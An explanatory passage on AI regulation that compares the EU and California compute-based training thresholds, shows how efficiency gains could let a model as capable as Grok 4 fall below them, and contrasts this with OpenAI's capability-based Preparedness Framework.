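The EU and California both set their thresholds by the compute used to train a model, not by how much compute the developer holds. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's act covers models above 10^26. A company could therefore triple its stock of chips without taking on a new duty under either threshold.

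A breakthrough in methods would make these thresholds less useful. Grok 4's training run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both. With a method ten times as efficient, an equally capable model would need 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold. With a method a hundred times as efficient, it would need 5 × 10^24, which is below both. Ordinary progress has the same effect more slowly. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model as good as Grok 4 would drop below California's threshold after about a year and a half and below the EU's after about three and a half years.

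The European Commission can still designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, but someone has to notice the model first. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework avoids this problem by rating what a model can do, regardless of how much compute went into it, but OpenAI wrote the framework itself and can change it at will.
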